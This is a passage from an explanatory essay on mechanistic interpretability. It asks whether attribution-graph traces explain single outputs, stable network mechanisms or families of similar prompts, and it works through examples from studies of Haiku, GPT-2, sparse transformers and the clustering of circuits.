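
A test on the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers with 95, gave less clear results. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into these numbers. They could predict that suppressing a final digit would change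 the answer's last digit and preserve its rough size, but they could not reliably predict the new last digit.

The regularities also depend on background conditions, as the one about generals and regiments does. Information about Jordan reaches the end of the sentence through attention heads, so its effect on the output depends on where those heads attend. The researchers froze the attention patterns, so they did not test this dependence. Glennan's account allows for exceptions, so the first condition can still be met, but the dependence on attention narrows the range of changes a trace can predict.

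### Does the arrangement come from outside?

The second condition rules out very little, since the arrangement only *may* come from chance or outside factors. *Dust in the Wind* questions why the definition includes this condition, and suggests that whether chance produced a given historical mechanism could be an empirical question. Glennan (2014), in *Aspects of Human Historiographic Explanation*, states the condition more strongly, saying that the organisation of an ephemeral mechanism *is* the result of chance or outside factors.

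A traced prompt meets even the stronger version in one respect, because the prompt comes from outside the network. Outside input alone does not make a mechanism ephemeral, since a washing machine also gets its laundry from outside. But laundry does not rearrange the machine, whereas a prompt rearranges the network's computation by determining which features are active and where the heads attend. With "Jordan" in the sentence, one set of features connects the name to the answer, and with another name it may be a different set.

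The Jordan prompt comes from a list that the researchers designed to test basic abilities such as recalling facts, so its selection was largely deliberate. This resembles Glennan's example of a plot against Barthes, in which people arrange the parts on purpose. A user's question in an ordinary conversation may be much more accidental.

Chance can matter more in longer answers, because each text token the program draws becomes part of the next input. If the program happens to draw "football" after the Jordan prompt, the next forward pass has to continue a sentence in which Jordan plays football. An early random choice can thus change which features are active for the rest of the answer. A trace of one step explains only that step.

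### Could the same arrangement occur again?

The comparison with Barthes becomes doubtful at the third condition. The arrangement is short-lived, because the activations belong to a single forward pass. But anyone with the weights and the prompt can rerun that pass, which is impossible for the events in Barthes's case. If each rerun counts as a separate instance, the mechanism can have as many instances as we like.

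A defender of this view can reply that a rerun repeats one arrangement without showing that it arises in other circumstances. If we could restore every detail of that street in Paris, down to the truck's speed and Barthes's last step, and the laws involved left no room for chance, he would die again. His death would still depend on an unusual coincidence, because its ephemerality depends on how easily a small difference would have prevented it.

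Glennan illustrates this with a marble and a bowl. A marble dropped anywhere inside the bowl ends up at the bottom, but one dropped on top of the upturned bowl can end up almost anywhere, depending on exactly where it lands and how it spins. Either marble could repeat its path if we repeated its drop exactly, but the second outcome is contingent because nearby starting points lead to different results.

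For a traced prompt, the equivalent test is to change the wording slightly and see whether the same arrangement of features produces the answer. Small changes sometimes matter a great deal. The 18-layer model does two-digit addition much better when the prompt begins with "calc:", while Haiku does not need this prefix. This shows that the two models differ in how much their answers depend on wording, which rerunning the original prompt could not show. It does not show how the internal arrangement changes.

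The features are also active on other texts, just as trucks and pedestrians are common. This alone does not conflict with the third condition, which concerns only how the parts are arranged. But if the same features connect in the same way on many prompts, the arrangement is an instance of a type, and the mechanism is not ephemeral.

How finely we describe the event affects this test, as it does for the First World War. At a fine grain, the event is that the network gave "basketball" exactly this logit after exactly these words. Even a small change in wording will usually change the number, so the arrangement that produced it may well be unique. At a coarser grain, the event is that the model named a famous athlete's sport, and the same mechanism might produce that for hundreds of athletes. One graph cannot show whether it does.

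### The case for stopping at one event

The strongest argument for this view is that much of the evidence in a trace concerns only its own prompt. *Circuit Tracing* calls its graphs "locally valid" and contrasts them with its long-term goal, a description whose units and connections hold globally. The researchers also group and label features by their role on the prompt. The group labelled "Michael Jordan" includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. This grouping is reasonable for explaining the output "basketball" on this prompt, but it would be risky to assume that the group stands for Jordan on every prompt.

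Explaining one event also doesn't require a general account. We can learn why Barthes died without knowing how most literary critics die. Similarly, the Jordan graph can be a good explanation of one logit even if the model recalls other athletes' sports differently. It would be a mistake to call the explanation a failure for that reason, because the question was only about that logit.

Tracing a single event matters most when a model makes a serious mistake. Suppose a lawyer asks a model for precedents and it invents a court case. Familiar names may have suppressed the model's "can't answer" features, as they do in Haiku. But the invented case might have another cause, such as wording in the question that implied the case existed. The general mechanism suggests where to look, but only investigating this prompt can show what happened.

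Such an investigation can go further than most historical ones. If the lawyer kept the full text and the model's weights have not changed, researchers can rerun the failure, then remove a suspected cause to see whether the mistake disappears. They may also need a comparison prompt to find relevant features that stayed inactive. The purpose is still to find out why the model failed on the first prompt, so adding a second does not make the result a general claim.

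Even as an explanation of a single event, the trace has limits. Error nodes may hide the path back to the lawyer's question. And if the false case name began with an unlikely random draw, a sensible remedy might change how the program chooses text tokens as well as the network.

### Is the network itself a stable mechanism?

The most serious objection is that a trained network looks much more like a washing machine than like Barthes's walk home. Its weights stay fixed, it applies the same operations to every prompt, and it can run any number of times. According to the mechanists who study such systems, one explains an event by showing that some type of mechanism produced it on some occasion. On that account, the Jordan trace only describes one operation of the network.

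This is also the kind of understanding that many researchers want. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that they should uncover the functional organisation of whole AI systems, because goals such as safety depend on knowing how the whole system works. Explaining one mistake may help us fix it but still tell us little about the next one.

*Dust in the Wind* sharpens the objection with an argument about an air raid. Suppose an army sends a group of aircraft to destroy a city, and would have sent another group if the first had been unavailable. The commanders planned the raid using what they knew about air raids in general. The actual raid is then an instance of a general mechanism and has that mechanism's stability, so by Glennan's definition it cannot be ephemeral, however particular its aircraft were. If every forward pass is an instance of one general mechanism, the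 same conclusion applies to every trace.

Glennan argues that stable parts and systems can produce arrangements that do not recur, and uses the Battle of Antietam, in the American Civil War, as an example. A few days before the battle, a Union corporal resting in a field had the extraordinary luck to find an envelope containing three cigars, wrapped in a copy of the orders by which the Confederate general Robert E. Lee had divided his army. The Union chain of command then worked as it normally did. Soldiers passed the orders upwards, staff officers checked that they were genuine, and General George McClellan set out to catch Lee's divided forces. A stable system thus helped bring about the battle as part of a one-off combination of events.

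On this reading, the weights correspond to the chain of command and the prompt to the envelope. The weights fix how the network will respond to any text, and the prompt determines which responses occur and in what combination. "A forward pass through this network" is a stable type, but it covers every output the model produces, right or wrong, so it cannot by itself explain why "basketball" had a higher logit than "football". To explain that, we need the particular features that were active, and their arrangement may or may not recur.

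The comparison is imperfect because many independent causes shaped what happened at Antietam, whereas a network's weights and prompt together determine every activation. A supporter of the objection could therefore say that the network produces the arrangement rather than merely taking part in it, and would produce it again from the same text. This is true, but it only concerns exact repetition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten text tokens. Most are nonsense, but many of the sensible ones will never occur twice. Fixed weights guarantee the same result for the same prompt, but this doesn't tell us how much two different prompts have in common inside the network.

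The number of possible prompts does not prove that traces are ephemeral, since a calculator can use one method for an enormous number of sums it has never received before. Defenders of this view may therefore have to stop calling some traces ephemeral, perhaps many. They can still make the more cautious claim that a trace can explain one output even when we do not know whether its mechanism recurs. Finding that out takes evidence from other prompts or from the weights.

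## Second view: a trace shows one run of a stable mechanism

Every prompt a model receives passes through the same weights. On the second view, the trained network is therefore a stable mechanism, and a trace of "Austin" or "basketball" shows one of its runs. A researcher who finds out how the network named one capital has then learned something about how it names others.

### Mechanisms and their operations

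According to Glennan, mechanists who study stable systems distinguish a mechanism from its operation. Each time a synapse operates, it produces a process, the firing of a neuron, which a scientist explains as the work of a known type of mechanism. The bubble account of the 2008 crash works in the same way. A market consists of buyers, sellers, products and money, and buyers respond to price changes in fairly regular ways, so markets produce bubbles under many conditions. We understand a particular crash by recognising it as "the same old story".

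A trained network fits this view well. A mechanism can come from engineering, like the washing machine, from natural selection, like the eye, or from geological accident, like the one behind Old Faithful's regular eruptions. Biologists can explain how meiosis works without knowing how it evolved, and researchers can likewise study a network without retracing its training. Mechanisms also contain smaller mechanisms. The system that delivers oxygen to the brain includes the heart, lungs and red blood cells, each with its own parts, much as a network has layers, heads and features.

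But this kind of explanation requires knowing the type of mechanism. Knowing that the weights are fixed is not enough to determine which parts work together to name capitals, or whether the same arrangement does so for every state. To find out, researchers have either studied many prompts of one kind or tried to read the mechanism from the weights.

### One circuit for a whole task

Before attribution graphs, researchers mostly looked for the *circuit* behind a task, meaning the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*,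 or IOI.

Let A be the name that should come next and B the giver's name. In the sentence above, the names appear in the order A, B, B, followed by the answer A, so researchers call this order ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the order is BABA. A simple rule works for both: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

The team generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the correct name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and its lead averaged 3.56. The team then worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output along a particular path with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the average lead fell. After finding the heads that affect the model's output directly,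 they looked for earlier heads that affect those.

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and register the repetition. At the end of the sentence, a second group uses this information to reduce the attention that a third group, the name movers, gives to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

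Almost all the evidence for this circuit consists of averages. To test it, the team switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing each head's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. They calculated a separate mean for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. The circuit kept 87% of the original average lead. The name movers' attention to the correct name was also an average, 0.59. It could have been about 0.59 on every sentence, or nearly 1 on some and much less on others. These averages don't show whether each sentence's trace looks like the circuit, and traces of IOI sentences do differ.

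The behaviour was also more stable than the parts that produced it. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A trace of the intact network would not reveal that these backup heads could do the job. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full network and compared the two. They differed little when the researchers removed random heads or whole groups, but the gap reached 87% of the original lead when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, so the circuit leaves out parts that matter under some conditions.

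Researchers already knew that *induction heads*, one group in the circuit, help a model continue a repeated sequence. In IOI sentences, these heads help mark where the repeated name first appeared. This partly fits the second view, since a stable mechanism can use one part for several purposes. But it also means researchers cannot work out what a part does from a single task.

Researchers still use the task as a test case, although GPT-2 small is a very old model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the sentences the model gets wrong and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is much lower than 99.3%, probably because a model can favour "Mary" over "John" and still rank some other word first. A circuit that accounts for the average lead of one name over the other does not explain those failures.

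### From one sum to ten thousand

The strongest evidence that a single trace can lead to a general mechanism comes from addition. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of final digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one of them leads to a feature for sums of around 92. Together, the features for sums ending in 5 and sums of around 92 lead to the answer 95.

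The feature for the pair 6 and 9 is one of many that the researchers call lookup-table features, because each matches certain inputs to part of a result. A trace shows that the model used one here, but a general argument explains why it needs them. With attention patterns held fixed, a feature's input before its threshold is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. It follows that

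input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4),

since both sides add up the same four contributions. Suppose a feature detected sums of 5 directly. Its input would exceed the threshold for 1+4 and for 2+3, so the left side would be more than twice the threshold. At least one input on the right would then exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step from the separate numbers. This holds for every sum, so it tells us something about the type of mechanism that no single trace could.

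To study addition more widely, the researchers ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. The grid completely describes the feature's behaviour on these problems. They then examined the virtual weights, which are the fixed strengths of the direct connections between features, for features active on at least ten of the prompts. Their interactive display of these connections in the smaller 18-layer model covers 2,931 features.

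Most of the connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the pair 6 and 9, but also from 7 and 8, which play no part in 36+59. The general graph therefore suggests how the model handles a sum such as 47+28, and a researcher could then check this. It also shows that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Until then, the model combines partial results, such as the sum's final digit and rough size.

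The grids also exposed mistakes. When the researchers had labelled features only from passages of text that activate them, they took a feature for the pair 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 often came next. The wrong label would do little harm to an explanation of 36+59, where both descriptions fit, but it would lead a researcher to expect the feature to be active on 47+28, when it is not. The researchers also confused features that estimate size with different precision, and could not always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were common in the text they had examined.

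Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can list every problem and know every answer. They can't list every way of making a harmful request, so labels for refusal features are probably less reliable than the addition labels were before the researchers corrected them.

Even for addition, this may not be the only general account. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. In their review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues note that attribution graphs do not recover this structure, perhaps because transcoders can "shatter" geometric patterns into many separate features. They describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57+39 but not directly how it computes *x*+*y*. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts largely agree, and that their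 features for size and for final digits are rough and precise versions of the same method. They also acknowledge that some of their less important features may be by-products of a periodic representation.

### Why the weights are hard to read

The researchers made the addition weights readable by leaving out most features. Virtual weights across the whole transcoder are much harder to interpret because all features read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost any two features have some connection. If two features are never active at the same time, their connection has no effect on any output, and researchers call it *interference*.

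For example, *Circuit Tracing* examines a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Some of its strongest virtual weights connect it to related features, including one for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others connect it to features with no clear relation to games. To see how common this is, the paper samples 1,000 features and checks their connections against about 150 million text tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion join features that were never active together in this sample, though some of those pairs may be active together on rarer texts.

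One remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly both features are active together. The researchers call the result *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

TWERA(*s*,*t*) = (E[*a*ₜ*a*ₛ] / E[*a*ₜ]) × *V*(*s*,*t*),

where *V*(*s*,*t*) is the virtual weight from source to target, *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the two activations, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with most weight given to places where the target is strongly active.

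Suppose the sample has only four text tokens, on which the target's activations are 0, 0, 2 and 2. One source has activations of 3, 0, 3 and 0 and a virtual weight of 0.4. The products of the source and target activations average 6/4 = 1.5, and the target's activations average 1, so the TWERA is (1.5 / 1) × 0.4 = 0.6. A second source has a much larger virtual weight of 2.0 but is active only on the first two tokens, where the target is inactive, so its TWERA is zero. The game feature's connections made much more sense when ranked by TWERA.

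TWERA has faults too. It gives high scores to some connections with extremely small virtual weights because their features are so often active together, so it does more than filter out interference. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and TWERA scores their connection zero, as if it were interference. It could therefore miss connections like those that suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features.

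The correction also weakens the argument from fixed weights. The virtual weights are the same on every prompt, but TWERA depends on which texts the researchers sample, so a sample of computer code could give different results from a sample of news. This may be no worse than describing how a heart works in a living body under normal conditions. But the description applies to the network on a certain range of text, and an unusual prompt may fall outside that range.

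Virtual weights and TWERA also leave out the information that attention heads move between positions. For 36+59, this includes bringing both numbers to the equals sign. Researchers could calculate the strength of each connection through every head, but they would still need to know where each head attends, and they would have to account for information that passes through several heads in turn.

Despite these problems, the method has had some success outside arithmetic. In Haiku, a general feature for harmful requests receives input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A researcher who finds the general feature in the trace of one refusal can tell from the weights that requests involving other kinds of harm may activate it too. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of the global connections hard to understand.

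### When features are too specific

Inferring a general mechanism from features also assumes that the same features take part on different prompts. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a feature for saying "during" should be, but each feature they examined was active on only some.

This is an example of *feature splitting*, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where people would expect a broad one. In a related problem, *feature absorption*, a narrow feature takes over some of a broader one's cases, so the broader feature might respond to every American city except New York and Los Angeles.

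Researchers get around the problem by sorting features by hand into groups called *supernodes*, as with the three "Digital" features in the acronym graph. They may group features that respond to similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar connections, depending on the point they want to make about the prompt. They tried automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping makes graphs readable, but it makes the second view harder to test. If the members of the "say 'during'" group differ from prompt to prompt, finding the group on two prompts may show only that researchers gave two sets of features the same name.

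The best reply is that the splitting comes at least partly from the transcoder rather than the network. Features tended to be less general in larger transcoders, even though Haiku itself did not change. The absence of a shared feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a shared mechanism. When researchers at the company Goodfire traced GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", they found features that help the model choose a later year, including one that responds only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from the way sparse transcoders represent a computation.

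If a transcoder's features don't show a shared mechanism, a trace built from them can't show it either. Smaller transcoders have more general features but capture less of the network's computation. Several groups have proposed a kind of sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder, that learns broad and narrow features together. Something similar for transcoders might let researchers choose how broadly to describe a mechanism. Until then, a group of features is more convincing when they have similar connections to later features, not only similar labels.

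### Networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the researchers have fewer routes to follow and don't need a transcoder.

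The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it, holding every other part at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (*dense*) models of similar ability. When they removed only the circuit, performance fell sharply.

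In the simplest example, the model closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, shows how knowing a type of mechanism can help predict errors on other prompts. The model detects each opening bracket and then averages the detector's values over all the text so far. If the detector has a value of 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly treat a long nested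 list as a flat one, and that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets. The full model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

An attribution graph for one short list could have shown that the model averages over the text, but not that it does the same on longer lists. Here the prediction followed from the circuit, and it held in the unpruned network. Supporters of the second view need successes like this, although so far this one covers only a few simple tasks. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each.

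They also asked whether someone could have found these circuits from the weights alone, without examples of the task. This seems possible for the quotation circuit, which uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. It seems unlikely for the bracket circuit, because its main components have 283 connections, and parts that the simplified description omits have another 1,217. Even in the quotation circuit, only some parts kept the same meaning across all the training data.

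*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, unlike those in the dense models it uses for comparison. Counting the zeros raises the fraction, but a zero is easy to explain because it does nothing. The paper also points out that the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. Its role in closing strings may therefore tell us little about what it does elsewhere.

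These results apply directly only to the sparse models, which take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a leading model. They have tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with components called *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

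The researchers call this work preliminary, and they accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. Such a model would still be a stable mechanism, with the same weights on every run, but nobody could explain its outputs as instances of a known type.

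## Third view: the mechanism belongs to a family of similar prompts

The original circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) rests on averages, which on the third view often hide differences between sentences. People group a set of prompts under the label "naming the indirect object", but the network may process some of them with one arrangement of parts and the rest with another. A task is therefore too broad a unit, and a single prompt is too narrow, because the network may process many other sentences in nearly the same way. The mechanism belongs to a *prompt family*, a group of prompts with similar traces, and researchers have to discover from the traces which prompts are in it.

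On this view, the mechanism behind a trace is a type mechanism, but its type covers only a family of similar prompts, not the whole task. If this is right, then when researchers separately trace many prompts from one task, the traces should fall into groups, with traces in the same group having more in common than traces from different groups.

### Tracing attention in the original network

Checking this takes thousands of traces, which is impractical if people have to sort each one's features by hand. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present an automatic method, ACC++, which improves on their earlier *attention-causal communication*. It needs one forward pass of the original network, with no replacement model or comparison prompts.

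ACC++ starts from an attention head that gives a large weight to some position and asks which earlier parts of the network caused it to do so. A head scores a query position *q* and a key position *k* with a table of numbers, *W*. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table into simple pieces, so that the score becomes

score(*q*, *k*) = Σᵣ *σ*ᵣ (*x*_q · *u*ᵣ)(*v*ᵣ · *x*_k).

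Each piece *r* consists of a direction *u*ᵣ for the query, a direction *v*ᵣ for the key and a strength *σ*ᵣ. The streams *x*_q and *x*_k are each the sum of the text token's representation and the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. Every combination of one earlier component and one direction is a candidate *signal*, and together the candidates account for the whole score.

The method then estimates how much each candidate raised the head's attention weight, taking into account competition from other positions. It removes candidates one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, and recalculates the weight after each removal until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that count as causes. The threshold is 2.5 times an even share of attention across the positions the head can attend to, which at the fourteenth text token is 2.5/14, or about 0.18.

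ACC++ traces a whole prompt backwards, starting from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It applies the same procedure to each attention head it reaches until no attention is left to explain. This produces a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are signals. For IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, these graphs averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier method.

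ACC++ uses the network's own components, so there is no substitute to check against the original. It also explains why heads attend where they do, which the first attribution graphs could not. But it treats each MLP layer as a single unit without explaining what happens inside, so it is better suited to studying a task like IOI, which depends heavily on attention, than to studying the lookup-table features found in addition.

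Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from passages in which it was strong, then tested the descriptions against random passages. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, two small open models that the team also traced. Most of the signals in a trace of Gemma therefore have no reliable description.

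### Measuring how alike two traces are

The team generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders (ABBA and BABA). The wordings included "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station". The team then traced the prompts in all three models.

To compare two traces, one can list the parts of each and calculate the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number of different parts in the two lists together:

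J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose two traces have 40 edges each and share 30 of them. Together they have 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 different edges, so their similarity is 30/50 = 0.6. If they also have 20 nodes each and share 18, they have 22 different nodes, and the similarity is 18/22, or about 0.82. The *Jaccard distance* is one minus the similarity, so these traces are 0.4 apart by their edges and 0.18 apart by their nodes. A researcher who put traces in the same family when their distance was below 0.3 would group these two if she compared nodes but separate them if she compared edges.

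Franco and colleagues compared their traces at three levels of detail. The coarsest level lists only the heads and MLP layers in a trace, out of 156 in GPT-2 Small. The next lists the connections between them, out of 10,296 possible ones. The finest also records which direction each signal used, which gives 658,944 possible entries. At each level, they clustered the traces by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. They clustered without using the wordings or name orders, then compared the clusters with those labels.

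### Three models, three patterns

The clusters differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, the main division was between ABBA and BABA sentences. In Pythia-160M, sentences clustered mainly by wording, with little sign of a division by name order. Gemma-2 2B somewhat separated the two orders, but not sharply, and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma is sensitive to finer details of a prompt than the ones they tracked.

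Separate clusters do not have to be far apart. The team's February 2026 preprint divides the average distance between traces in each group by the average for all prompts, so a ratio well below 1 means that the group's traces are unusually alike. For GPT-2 Small, the ratios were 0.98 for ABBA and 0.96 for BABA. About half of all pairs of prompts share a name order, so pairs with different orders must have a ratio of about 1.03. Traces with the same name order were therefore only about 6% closer, on average, than traces with different orders. Gemma's ratios, 1.00 and 0.98, were hardly higher, yet the preprint cites them as evidence that Gemma has no consistent circuit for each template. A small difference can still produce clear clusters if it is consistent across many prompts, as it probably was in GPT-2.

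Some wordings formed much tighter groups. Prompts that begin "When Jack and Kelly got a ring at the store" and end "decided to give it to" had a ratio of 0.85 in GPT-2 and 0.78 in Pythia. So even in GPT-2, wording as well as name order makes traces alike.

The team also wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in Gemma and in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most heads and MLP layers appeared in traces from all four languages, but the signals often differed, and the traces clustered by language. Gemma's traces therefore formed recognisable groups, although they had formed no clear ones among the English prompts. In Gemma, the distances between languages matched linguists' measures of how close they are in syntax and ancestry. Four languages make only six pairs, so this is weak evidence that the match would hold more widely.

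### Representative circuits

Nobody can read 1,500 graphs, so Franco and colleagues choose one trace to stand for each group. This *representative circuit* is the trace with the smallest total distance to all the others:

*ĉ* = argmin over *c* of Σᵢ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*),

where *d* is the Jaccard distance and both *c* and *c*ᵢ are traces in the group. If trace A is 0.2 from B and 0.3 from C, and B is 0.4 from C, the totals are 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for C, so A is the representative. The measure favours a typical trace, and the one it selects always comes from a real prompt. An average of many traces, by contrast, might combine parts that never work together.

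In GPT-2 Small, the two representatives come from these sentences:

- ABBA: "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"
- BABA: "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"

Some parts, such as head 9 in layer 5, did the same work in both sentences and received nearly identical signals. But head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers that copy the answer to the end of the sentence, received very different ones. In the BABA sentence, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same kind of signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This cannot work in the ABBA sentence, where the answer, "Justin", comes first, so the name mover relies there on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

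In both sentences, the name mover attends to the correct name and copies it, but it finds the name in different ways. A classification by parts would therefore group the two traces together, while one that also includes the signals would separate them.

Pythia's families differ less. Franco and colleagues compared the representatives for "were working at the" and "were commuting to the". The two circuits were highly similar, but the trace for "commuting to" includes an extra attention head. That phrase adds a second "to" to the sentence, and the extra head marks the final "to" as the one before the recipient's name. It seems more natural to call this one mechanism with an extra step than two mechanisms, even though the traces fall into different clusters.

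The team's main claim has also changed since the preprint, which concluded that circuits should be treated as "families of mechanisms rather than single task-level objects". The version that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted for 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, drops "Highly" from the preprint's title. In the abstract, the team claims that the traces "form well-defined clusters" and that heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters. The appendix still contrasts distinct circuit families with a single universal circuit. "Well-defined" fairly describes GPT-2's clusters, but it is hard to reconcile with the appendix's account of Gemma.

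### When one circuit hides two mechanisms

If a task does contain several mechanisms, the usual way of finding circuits is likely to miss them. Most methods score how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections that score highest. They return one circuit whether or not the network handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks in one dataset.

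One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was *entity binding*, in which a model reads which object is in which box, for example a key in box D and a rose in box C. It then has to finish a sentence about the contents of box D with "key". The researchers measured each circuit's *faithfulness*, or how much of the full network's performance it preserves:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)).

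Here *m* is the lead in logit of the right answer over a wrong one, *C* is the circuit, *G* is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part switched to its activity on a different prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the network, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. The model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had these scores:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
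|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's prompts, so the tasks appear to use different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixed dataset does well on both tasks. It is largely a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who did not know that the dataset was mixed could easily take the high scores as evidence of a single mechanism.

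The next question was whether this also happens within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the correct answer. In IOI, for example, they compared sentences about two people with sentences about three. They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. Across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the results for 136 pairs of variants were:

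| Task | Transferred both ways | Transferred one way | Transferred neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence that variants of one task can use different mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. Others may be small, since any shortfall larger than the noise counts as a failure.

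The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In sequence completion, where a model continues a repeated sequence, every circuit worked on every other variant in all three models. Addition had no two-way failures, though two of its five pairs transferred in only one direction. Both tasks had few variants, and others might have exposed a difference. Even so, anyone who holds the third view has to allow that for some tasks the family may be the whole task.

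### Finding the groups automatically

In these tests, the researchers chose the variants in advance. Rai and colleagues instead discover groups from the data by adding a step before the usual search for a circuit. They score every connection on each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, and group prompts with similar sets. They then find a circuit for each group.

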